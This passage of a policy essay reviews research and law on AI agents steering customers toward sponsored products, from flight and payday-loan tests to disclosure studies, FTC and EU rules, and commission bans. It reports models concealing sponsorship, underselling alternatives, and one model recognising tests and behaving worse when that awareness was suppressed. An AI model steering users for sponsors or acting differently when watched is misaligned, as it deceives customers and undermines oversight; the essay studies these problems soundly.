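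In these tests, the system prompt asked the model to favour the sponsors, so a high rate partly shows that the model obeys the deployer. Wu and colleagues answer that the prompt only suggested this and left the model free to refuse. That is a fair description of the payday loan test, where the prompt asked the model to promote the lenders only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. It is less convincing for the flight test, because one version of the prompt simply told the model to guide customers towards the sponsors.

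Which of the two companies is to blame may not matter much for oversight. A deployer can make an agent steer customers by adding one sentence to the system prompt, and most models do little to prevent it. Instructions to protect the customer are less dependable. When the prompt told models to act only in the customer's interest, many became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to, often recommending it in over 90% of trials. A deployer therefore has to test whether its protective instructions work.

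### The replication

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments a month later on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average (range 17% to 81%), and all ten did so more often for richer users.

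The researchers also isolated the effect of wealth by telling GPT-3.5 Turbo exactly how much money the user had. The user got the sponsored recommendation in 10% to 15% of trials with $500 and in 88% to 93% with $200,000, so a model can respond strongly to wealth alone. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points. The paper presents a close match between its regression and the original one as a successful replication, but the two regressions scaled their inputs differently, so the match is little evidence that the result replicated.

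The first attempt at the replication went wrong in three ways, none of which produced an error message:

- The AI judge that scored the answers could write only 64 tokens (short pieces of text). It used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program marked every answer as unclear. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when it should have been around 65% with that judge.
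- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The program saved an empty reply and never scored the answer.
- The judge could read the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. The judge took this as disclosure to the user, and the rate of concealed sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

Two of these mistakes would have made a bad agent look safe, and the published description of the original experiment was not detailed enough to prevent them. If regulators accept test results from deployers, they should also ask for the code and the raw conversations.

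In the payday loan test, Maier and colleagues counted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as promoting a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten other models in 958 of 1,000. They scored the answers by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so an answer that warned the user against payday loans would also count as promotion. After reading 30 random answers from the two sponsored-service tests, they estimated that fewer than 2% were miscounted this way. Thirty answers are too few to support that estimate, because even if all 30 were scored correctly, the true share of miscounted answers could be over 9%. The models clearly mention these lenders very often to people in financial trouble, but the exact rate of promotion is uncertain.

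The most useful result for customers is that a short request, which they can add themselves, sharply reduced sponsored recommendations. When the user asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten models and from 53% to zero in the two from OpenAI. The paper's title credits the table. But the request also told the model to choose on price, and a request that did only this cut the rate to 2.4%, so the table may have added little. The request also works only when the cheaper product is on the model's list and the customer thinks to ask, which someone who needs rent money by Friday is unlikely to do.

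### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a tester holds 300 random test conversations with an agent and finds no violations. If the agent's true violation rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean conversations would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After any clean test, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is roughly three divided by the number of conversations.

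If the tester does find violations, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of conversations)

If 5% of 1,000 test conversations contain violations, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0135, or about 1.4 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%.

| What the tester wants to show | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| The violation rate is below 10% | 30, all clean |
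| The violation rate is below 1% | 300, all clean |
| The violation rate is below 0.1% | 3,000, all clean |
| The violation rate is 5%, give or take 1.4 points | 1,000 |
| A sponsor raises the rate of bad recommendations from 5% to 7% | About 2,200 with the sponsor and 2,200 without |

The last row is calculated for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This comparison needs the most conversations because both rates are uncertain. It also matters most for detecting steering, since a recommendation is suspect if it changes with who is paying. An outside tester cannot remove the sponsor from the system prompt, so the deployer would have to supply a copy of the agent that the regulator can alter.

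How strict the target should be depends on the number of customers as well as the product. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of a million conversations breaks it 10,000 times.

These figures assume that the conversations are independent, but conversations that repeat the same script usually are not. Suppose a tester runs ten scripts 100 times each, and results within a script are weakly correlated, at 0.1. The 1,000 conversations then provide about as much information as 92 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.4 points to about 4.5. A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more by writing new scripts than by repeating old ones. Wu and colleagues ran many trials but used only one route and a dozen ways of asking for the flight, so their rates are precise for that booking but are much weaker evidence about hotels or insurance.

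### Developers' tests for manipulation

AI developers run their own tests, but they disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the most serious risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks, choosing to address it through usage policies and rules for model behaviour instead. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November, it reported that the model was better at manipulating people than non-AI material was, but not significantly better than earlier models, and that it did not reach the level that triggers extra precautions.

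In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues. In it, 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The finance part used simulated investments, and the health part looked at which dietary supplements people preferred. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

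The model could do both when told to, but it was not necessarily most effective where it used the most tactics. Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the model was least effective on health. Automated tests, which count tactics in a transcript, can therefore show that an agent tries to manipulate people, but not whether it succeeds. Measuring that requires real participants, as does measuring what people buy, which an experiment on sponsored books has done.

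These tests are useful for comparing models, but they are poor at predicting what a particular shop's agent will do. The developer usually runs them before any deployer has added a sales target or a sponsor, and the flight experiment showed how much one such instruction can change what an agent does. The developer also decides what to test, which results to publish and how much manipulation is acceptable.

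### When test results do not match real use

The tobacco experiments suggest that the choice of tester may be the largest source of error. A scripted customer who states an income, a goal and a budget in one message is unrealistic in much the same way as a neatly dressed non-smoker asking for Marlboros. Real customers are vague, change their minds and mention things unrelated to the purchase. Many have used the same assistant for months. Testers who had bought sweets from a clerk for a week got very different results than strangers did, and an agent that remembers its users may likewise treat a new test account differently from an old one. Testers could base their scripts on reviews of real conversations and keep some accounts in ordinary use for months before a test.

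The AI judge can also be wrong. Maier and colleagues had three judges score the same 1,000 answers, and the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The judges agreed least about whether an answer had concealed the sponsorship, with rates from 5% to 34%. This casts some doubt on the high concealment rates in the original study, which used only one judge.

People can correct for a judge's errors if they measure them first. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 4% of clean conversations. If the true violation rate is 5%, it will flag 8.3% of conversations (0.9 × 5% + 0.04 × 95%). Human reviewers should therefore score a random sample of the same conversations, including clean ones, before anyone relies on the judge's figure.

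Test results also go out of date. Maier and colleagues got a sponsored recommendation from GPT-4o in 45% of trials, well below the rate they had calculated from the original paper, and they suspect OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Developers have since replaced even the newest models in the original study. Testers should therefore report the date, model version and system prompt with each result.

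A harder problem is that some models can detect a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model's output mentioned being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model's behaviour got somewhat worse. Testers can make tests harder to spot by using long, realistic conversations and removing details that only a test would contain, such as a user with exactly two flights to choose from.

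Companies can also cheat deliberately. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015. A deployer could similarly give a more careful version of its agent to accounts it believed belonged to a regulator. Testers should therefore use the public app through ordinary accounts and compare the results with those from the copy the deployer supplied.

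This kind of testing needs legal protection, because many companies' terms of service prohibit fake accounts and automated use. Hawaii dealt with a similar obstacle in 1997 by passing a law that exempts minors from prosecution when they buy tobacco as part of a supervised test, according to the state's Department of Health.

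## Disclosures, warnings and independent advice

Recordings and tests help a regulator catch sellers who mislead people. Disclosure rules rely partly on the customer, who is supposed to take into account the risks or payments that the seller must reveal. Legislators like these rules because they cost little and leave every product on sale.

For a disclosure to work, customers have to notice it, understand it and choose differently because of it. The losses at each step compound. If 60% of customers notice a warning, 60% of those understand it and a third of those act on it, the warning changes the choices of only 12% of customers.

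### Warnings on cigarettes and bets

American cigarette packets have carried written warnings since 1966. The current four, which date from a 1984 law, are small and easy to overlook. In 2001 Canada introduced large warnings with pictures, such as diseased mouths and lungs, and more than 130 countries now require picture warnings.

Noel Brewer and colleagues compared text and picture warnings on cigarette packets in a trial published in 2016. For four weeks, they put labels on the packets of 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina. One group got the existing text warning on the side of the packet, and the other got a picture warning across the top half of the front and back. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit during the trial, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week.

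The pictures drew more attention and started more conversations, but the team later found they changed almost none of the smokers' beliefs about smoking. The smokers already knew cigarettes were dangerous, and the pictures probably just made them think about the danger more often. A US appeals court struck down the FDA's first set of pictures in 2012, partly because it thought they appealed to emotion rather than informed people. The FDA issued a new set in 2020, and a Texas court put it on hold in January 2025. The pictures' benefit may be smaller than Brewer's trial suggests. In a three-month trial of 357 smokers in San Diego, published in 2021, picture packets made smokers think more about quitting but did not measurably reduce their smoking.

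British gambling messages looked less promising from the start because the industry wrote them. In 2015 a group founded by four large bookmakers introduced the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", with "fun" in larger letters than the rest. Philip Newall, Lukasz Walasek and Elliot Ludvig tested it on 506 football fans who had bet on sports before. The fans took about 41% of the bets they were offered when the slogan appeared and 38% when it did not, so there was no sign that the slogan helped. The industry switched to "Take time to think" in 2021, and a later experiment found no benefit from that slogan either.

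Neither slogan contains any information about the risk. Wording matters even when a message does contain that information. Newall and colleagues found that gamblers understood "this game keeps 10% of all money bet on average" better than "this game has an average percentage payout of 90%", although the two are equivalent. Bookmakers earn a lot from customers who do not stop, so they have little reason to look for the most effective wording. In 2023 the British government promised to replace the industry's messages with independently written ones. A deployer that writes its own agent's disclosures has much the same incentive as a bookmaker.

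### Advisers who admit a conflict

Since 2020, US brokers and investment advisers have had to give retail customers a short summary of their fees and conflicts of interest. A customer who reads that her adviser earns commission still has to work out how much worse this makes the advice, with almost no information to help her.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest in an experiment published in 2005. One student saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Another student, the adviser, could examine the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In some of the pairs where the adviser earned more for a high guess, the guesser knew how the adviser was paid.

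Conflicted advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guesser did not know about the conflict, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with about $17 among guessers who did not know, and they earned less money. Advisers earned more when the guesser knew about the conflict.

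Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and that they felt less guilty about giving biased advice to someone who had been warned. A second set of experiments in 2011, using house prices, supported both explanations. Disclosure can also put pressure on customers to follow the advice. In experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people trusted advice less after a disclosure but were more likely to follow it, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

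Other researchers have found weaker effects. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters ran a similar experiment in 2013 in which disclosure neither helped nor hurt. In a field experiment with nearly 2,000 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, some received a letter about their doctor's payments from industry before an appointment. Those who got the letter knew more about the payments afterwards but trusted the doctor no less.

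The most encouraging result comes from a 2014 study in which Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, a choice Cain's advisers did not have. Those who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down. Disclosure therefore seems to work better by embarrassing sellers into dropping a conflict than by teaching customers to correct for it. Embarrassment may have less effect on a shop whose AI agent earns most of its profit from sponsors.

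### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure on people choosing a product with an AI agent. The 2,012 participants, all American e-book readers, each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked with a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. The software randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

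| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to take sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

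The detection score is based on the books a participant named as promoted, and is the share of them that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between the first two rows could be chance. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly.

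The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a 12-point reduction to a slight increase, so the result does not prove that labels are useless. Even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half of the participants with a sponsored book. This comparison is also a little weaker than the others because the labelled group took part in a separate study, about two weeks after the unlabelled group.

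The detection scores help to explain why. Without labels, only 22.3% of participants who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored. Most people failed to notice the bias. With labels, the average score was still only 35.1%, even though the chatbot had marked the sponsored books on the screen. This score may understate how many people noticed, because some may have seen the label but not thought of an openly labelled promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. If so, the disclosure failed at the second step, understanding.

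Labels also did little to restrain the models, which promoted labelled books with almost the same tactics as unlabelled ones and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### Underselling the alternatives

In the transcripts, chatbots told to persuade nearly always praised sponsored books in glowing terms and wrote on average 67 more words about them than about the others. They also tailored the pitch to the reader. Outright fabrication was rare, and only three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the rest.

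Caveats and warnings about the other books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them, were the strongest predictors that a reader would choose a sponsored book. Personal tailoring came third. These are correlations, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation, and some readers may have both prompted the tactics and already been inclined to choose a sponsored book.

A check for unsubstantiated claims would pass most of these conversations, since a dull description of a good book contains little that is false. But the pattern is easy to measure across many conversations. The neutral chatbot described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same language, so an auditor with the list of sponsors could compare the length of descriptions and the number of caveats. The chatbots that hid their intent still wrote 29 more words about sponsored books, a difference that an auditor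 with a few hundred chats would probably notice, though a customer would not notice it in one.

The experiment does not show that the readers were worse off. Sponsored books were a random fifth of the selection, so they should have been as good as the rest on average, and they cost the reader nothing extra. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but the evidence is fairly weak, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book worth about $7. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book.

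Choosing a cheap e-book in a single session also differs greatly from choosing a pension. People may think harder about a large purchase, and after weeks of use they may grow suspicious of an assistant or come to trust it more. The 61% figure is not an upper limit, because a real sponsor would also target the customers most likely to want its product, which random assignment ruled out.

### Advertisements inside the answer

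*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were not shopping. They used a chatbot that inferred their interests from the conversation, picked a relevant product and worked it into its answers. The 179 participants got no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. Among those who got labelled ones, 49% still noticed no advertising. The sample was small, so the exact share is uncertain, but the result agrees with the low detection scores in the book experiment.

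Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Those who saw labelled advertisements found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that compared the labelled and unlabelled versions on user ratings alone would therefore drop the label.

The disclosure was in the bottom right corner of the screen, and very few people clicked on it. Several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. This suggests that a label suits conversation less well than a rule that an agent must answer truthfully when a user asks whether anyone is paying for a recommendation. The agent should probably also mention any payment unprompted, since most people who do not suspect one will not ask.

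### The law on hidden advertising

US law has dealt with disguised advertisements for decades. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) treats an advertisement as deceptive if people would mistake it for independent content and this would affect what they do. One of its oldest examples is a 1960s newspaper column of paid promotion that looked like restaurant reviews. The FTC suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" beside it, but warned that some advertisements imitate an article so closely that the label would not prevent the deception. A sponsored sentence in the middle of a chatbot's answer comes close to that case.

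The FTC takes the same view of search engines. People expect results in order of relevance, so a search engine that ranks a result higher for money must disclose this clearly. In a 1976 case about encyclopaedia salesmen who posed as researchers to get into people's homes, the FTC held that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. By the same reasoning, if an assistant invites users to ask for impartial advice and the advice isn't impartial, a label disclosing this at the checkout may not be enough.

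In a 2023 post, FTC staff applied these principles to generative AI, writing that people should know if an answer is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The agency reportedly took the post down in 2025, but the 2015 statement sets out the same principles.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader policy. Under its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could be deceiving users if it steers its model away from the aims they set or would reasonably expect, unless it makes clear that the model has other priorities. *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, explains that a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further a model departs from what users expect,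 the more visible and persistent the disclosure has to be. Ordinary mistakes by the model would not count as steering.

Comments closed on 31 July, and the statement still appears to be a proposal. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law.

The literal wording of the FTC's proposed statement covers a chatbot that pushes a sponsor's flights, but the FTC announced it as a response to companies that distort answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives". The agency singled out a Colorado law on AI discrimination as one that may force companies to do this. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025.

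Bilal Sayyed, who once ran the FTC's policy planning office, is one of several critics of the proposal. He supports parts of it, including the principle that a company's motive is no defence. But Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objects that the FTC assumed what users expect instead of gathering evidence. He argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to promise anything, and notes that the FTC concedes that users expect a model to balance several aims. He also objects that the FTC has not explained which hidden aims are acceptable, that its examples of bad steering all lean left, and that it exempts some safety refusals without analysing them.

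*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) goes further and asks the FTC to withdraw the statement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the two other groups argue that the Constitution protects a developer's choices about what its model writes, as it protects a newspaper's editing, and that a government agency must not decide which answers are accurate. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) adds that the FTC identified no consumer who had been deceived. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, objects that the proposal treats work to remove discrimination from AI systems as a form of deception, and also wants it dropped.

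Most of these objections are much weaker when the hidden aim is a sponsor's. An investigator can check whether the sponsor paid, without deciding the correct answer about a marriage or a historical dispute, and buyers clearly care about such payments. Sayyed would limit the theory to verifiable statements, and a company's promise that advertisers do not influence its answers is one. The FTC could therefore act against paid steering under its older rules, whatever happens to the proposal.

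### What EU law requires

In the EU, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure that people interacting with their systems know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

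Neither duty requires an agent to disclose who is paying. A shopping agent can identify itself as an AI, mark its text correctly and then promote a sponsor's mattress, as long as it doesn't violate the Act's separate ban on manipulation. Duties to disclose payment come from other EU laws. Consumer law bans undisclosed paid ranking in search results, and the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark each advertisement, name the advertiser and explain why the user is seeing it. Lawmakers wrote both with lists and feeds in mind, and it is unsettled how far they apply to a recommendation within a chatbot's answer.

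### Advertisements that only an agent sees

All these rules depend on a person seeing the label. When a customer's own agent does the shopping, the advertisement reaches the agent first. For *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for such advertisements in November 2026 on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which AI agents call outside tools such as a shop's product search. The server's reply goes to the model, which determines whether the customer is told about the advertisement or its label.

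Advertising is still rare on these servers. Of 101,363 open servers, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of it. This is a minimum, because the researchers could not test servers that require a login. They also found 173 advertising networks that target agents, so the number of servers with advertising will probably grow.

Disclosures were poor in the 6,499 advertisements that the researchers collected from 226 servers. They looked for five elements, including a sponsored label, the advertiser's name and the reason for the selection. Only 9.3% of the advertisements had the label, and 42% had none of the five elements. About 65% of the links hid their destination. Many servers changed their advertisements when the query showed an intention to buy, but no tool disclosed more in response.

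Agents easily notice even small labels, and they react to them more than people do. In experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite, a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose an item, while the book buyers barely responded to one. This gives sellers a new reason to leave the label off, so voluntary labelling would put honest sellers at a disadvantage.

The effect also depends on whom the agent works for. It weakened when the system prompt named a booking platform. Suppose an agent asks a server for hotel rooms under $150 and receives five, one of which pays a commission. If the reply marks that room, an agent working for the traveller can judge it on price and location and mention the payment, but one working for the platform can use the mark to choose which room to recommend.

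Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard set of fields for every paid item: sponsorship, advertiser, reason for selection, commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The customer's app would display these fields whatever the model wrote. This is sensible, because models that favour a sponsor often fail to mention it, as the flight-booking tests showed. The server's operator would still have to fill in the fields honestly, though auditors could catch some cheating by comparing them with the commission codes in the links. Operators inserted more than half of the advertisements whose links the researchers traced, so a rule that covered only advertising networks would miss much of the market.

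### Educators with nothing to sell

Customers learn from a disclosure that advice may be biased, but it does not give them better advice. Some health systems offer doctors better advice through academic detailing, a method copied from the drug industry. A trained educator, often a pharmacist, visits doctors in their offices but has no product to sell. The educator asks how the doctor treats a condition, recommends what the evidence supports and leaves well-designed leaflets.

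Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai published the first large trial in 1983. They randomly assigned 435 doctors who prescribed certain overused drugs, including a weak painkiller, to be offered visits, to receive only the printed material, or to receive nothing. Doctors who were offered visits cut their prescribing of these drugs by 14% compared with those who received nothing, while those who received only the printed material did not change significantly. This suggests that a web page alone may not be enough to counter a persuasive AI agent.

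Later trials found smaller but fairly consistent effects. A 2007 Cochrane systematic review covered 69 trials of educational visits to more than 15,000 health professionals. The median improvement in prescribing was 4.8 percentage points, so if half of a doctor's prescriptions followed the guideline before the visit, about 55% would afterwards. Many trials measured prescribing from prescription records, which is much better evidence than asking doctors what they learned.

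Independent advice programmes are hard to fund. A drug company earns its money back from every successful sales visit, while an independent programme needs a public body or insurer to fund it every year. Australia's national service, NPS MedicineWise, closed at the end of 2022 after the government withdrew its funding.

### A second opinion for AI users

An equivalent for AI users could be a second agent, with no sponsors, that reviews a recommendation before the customer accepts it. It would need the conversation, the products available and the payments behind them, which are much the same records as a good sales log contains. For the $95 travel card, it might write: "You said you never travel. The same bank has a card with no fee, and the bank earns $120 if you take the travel card." Because steering seems to rely so heavily on underselling the alternatives, the second agent should describe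 them properly as well as criticise the sponsored choice.

Few customers are likely to seek a second opinion themselves. Britain's Pension Wise service offers people over 50 free, impartial guidance on their pensions. In a trial published in 2020, about 3% of pension savers attended an appointment when their pension company handled their enquiry in the usual way, compared with about 11% when the company offered to book the appointment for them. Asking an assistant for a neutral table of options takes even less effort, but the customer still has to think of it. The second opinion should therefore appear automatically for loans, investments and other large decisions, but not for small purchases such as detergent.

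A levy on sponsors could pay for the service, as British financial firms pay for pension guidance. One per cent of ChatGPT's advertising revenue, at its August 2026 rate, would be $10 million a year. The body that runs the service should not depend for its contract on the companies it criticises, or it will have the same problem as the bookmakers' slogans.

The second agent could also be wrong or biased. If it ran on the same model as the first, both might have the same blind spots, and its developer might have sponsors of its own. Customers might tire of the interruptions and click past them. Researchers could settle some of this cheaply by repeating the book experiment with a random half of the participants hearing from the second agent before they choose. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people in each group, which is enough to detect a change of around ten percentage points.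 Detecting a smaller benefit would take a larger trial, and for a $7 book, a benefit that small might not be worth the interruption.

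## Rules on how sellers are paid, and what AI agents are trained to maximise

Labels and second opinions do not change the seller's motive. An adviser who earns £500 if the customer buys, and nothing otherwise, has a reason to exaggerate in every meeting, and a supervisor will check only a few of those meetings. Some regulators therefore regulate how sellers are paid as well as what they say. In Britain, a scandal over loan insurance was a major reason for these rules.

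### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments after an illness, an accident or the loss of a job. British banks began selling it in the early 1990s and sold nearly 50 million policies over the next 20 years, according to IBTimes UK. The UK Supreme Court's *Plevin (Respondent) v Paragon Personal Finance Limited (Appellant)* (2014) describes how lenders often charged a single premium at the start and added it to the loan. Customers therefore paid interest on the insurance too. The Independent reported that PPI could add £3,000 to a £7,500 loan.

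Customers got little for this money. Insurers paid out 14% of PPI premiums in claims, compared with 54% for home insurance. Britain's competition regulator estimated that the 12 largest sellers earned a 490% return on equity from PPI in 2006, according to Retail Banker International.

Commission could take much of the premium for payment protection insurance (PPI). Susan Plevin borrowed £34,000 through a broker in 2006 and paid £5,780 for PPI. The broker kept £1,870, the lender kept £2,280, and the insurer received the remaining £1,630. CMS Law-Now's *Hearing the lion's roar* (2014) explains that nobody told her 71.8% of her premium was commission. The Supreme Court ruled that hiding such a large commission made her relationship with the lender unfair.

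Bank staff also had a personal financial incentive to sell. At one firm described in the FSA's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), staff could earn a bonus of up to 100% of their salary for selling loans and PPI, but only if at least half of their customers took the insurance. Someone just short of half near the end of the bonus period could lose the whole bonus if the next few customers declined, whether or not those customers needed the insurance. Many people bought policies they could never claim on because they were self-employed or already had a medical condition. Others did not realise that the insurance was optional.

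By mid-2008 the FSA had fined 12 firms over PPI sales. The Competition Commission's *PPI — Final Report* (2009) then announced a ban on single-premium policies and on selling PPI within seven days of a loan, so that customers could shop around. Barclays challenged the seven-day rule, which took effect only in 2012.

According to the FCA, customers eventually made more than 32.4 million complaints about PPI, and firms paid compensation in over 80% of the cases where the customer had held a policy. The FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* puts the total paid from January 2011 to December 2019 at £38.3 billion, about ten times what customers paid in PPI premiums in 2007. Firms were still paying when the series ended, so the final total was higher. Wired-Gov's *Action needed now to protect taxpayers from further mis-selling* reports that claims companies brought 80% of the PPI complaints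 that went to the official ombudsman in 2014–15, although the service was free, and typically kept between a quarter and a third of the customer's compensation.

The same MPs called sales incentives a key factor in mis-selling. They were probably right, but a bank earning such high returns on PPI would have wanted to sell it even if it had paid its staff fixed salaries.

### How pay schemes got round their own safeguards

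The FSA reviewed pay at 22 financial firms in 2010 and 2011 and found that 20 of them had features that encouraged mis-selling. The worst schemes made one extra sale worth far more than the sales before it. At one firm, staff who reached a target could have their whole month's bonus multiplied by up to eight. Suppose each sale earns £10 and the 50th triggers the full multiplier. The bonus is £490 after 49 sales and £4,000 after 50, so the 50th sale is worth £3,510 to the seller.

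Many firms said they also rewarded quality, but these safeguards were often weak. One had a "quality gateway" that staff could pass with any number of unsuitable sales, provided they did well on other measures. In December 2013 the FCA fined two banks in the Lloyds group £28 million over incentives for selling investments and insurance other than PPI. At Lloyds TSB, 229 advisers received a bonus even though all their sales that the bank checked were unsuitable or potentially unsuitable. One adviser in the group sold policies to himself, his wife and a colleague to avoid demotion.

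Cutting bonuses did not necessarily remove the pressure to sell. In a 2012 survey of bank staff by the consumer group Which?, reported by MoneySavingExpert (2012), 41% said sales incentives had fallen, but 81% said the pressure to meet targets was the same or worse. A rule on pay therefore also has to cover targets, promotion and the threat of dismissal.

### What happened when commission was banned

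Since 31 December 2012, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommend to ordinary customers. Advisers agree a fee with the customer instead. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the FCA found that sales had moved from products that used to pay high commission to those that had paid little or none. Product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commission, although some customers were paying more for advice. The review had no control group, and advisers had to gain higher qualifications at the same time. But higher qualifications alone would not obviously explain why sales moved away from the products that had paid high commission.

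The ban's main drawback may be that fewer people can get advice. Several large banks stopped advising ordinary savers around the time it began. A 2016 review by the government and the FCA found that the share of advice firms that wanted customers to have more than £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. A saver with £10,000 will rarely pay £1,000 for advice, though commission could cost her as much without her noticing. The share of adults taking advice later recovered a little, from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020. Since April 2026, British firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", suggesting products to groups of customers in similar circumstances without giving each customer full advice.

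Australia's ban on "conflicted remuneration", meaning payments that could reasonably be expected to influence advice, became compulsory in July 2013. It let many existing commissions continue until the end of 2020 and exempted most life insurance. In 2014 the regulator, ASIC, reviewed 202 pieces of life insurance advice. The advice broke the law in 45% of cases where the adviser received a large upfront commission, and in 7% of cases where the adviser was paid differently. The gap is large, though the two groups of advisers may also have differed in other ways. Australia has capped life insurance commissions since 2018.

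Large institutions could still favour their own products, because they didn't need a commission to profit from selling them. In 2018 ASIC reported that at Australia's five largest advice businesses, the businesses' own products made up 21% of the lists advisers could choose from but received 68% of customers' money.

Financial advice also became scarcer and more expensive in Australia. The number of advisers fell from about 28,000 at the start of 2019 to about 16,000 in 2022, and the median fee rose by about 40% between 2018 and 2021. Much of this probably had other causes, since the government introduced tougher exams and most of the big banks left the business after a public inquiry into misconduct.

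### Drug representatives and casino hosts

GlaxoSmithKline tried to change its representatives' pay without an industry-wide rule. It dropped individual sales targets in the United States in 2011, and its 2012 agreement with the US government required it to keep that policy. In December 2013, five months after Chinese police accused its staff of bribing doctors, it promised to do the same worldwide. Bonuses would depend on representatives' knowledge, the service they gave doctors and the company's overall results.

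In 2019 the company brought back individual sales incentives for some representatives. There seems to be no public study of whether the original change improved what doctors heard or prescribed. The reversal shows that a voluntary policy can be hard to keep when competitors still pay for sales and can hire away the best salespeople.

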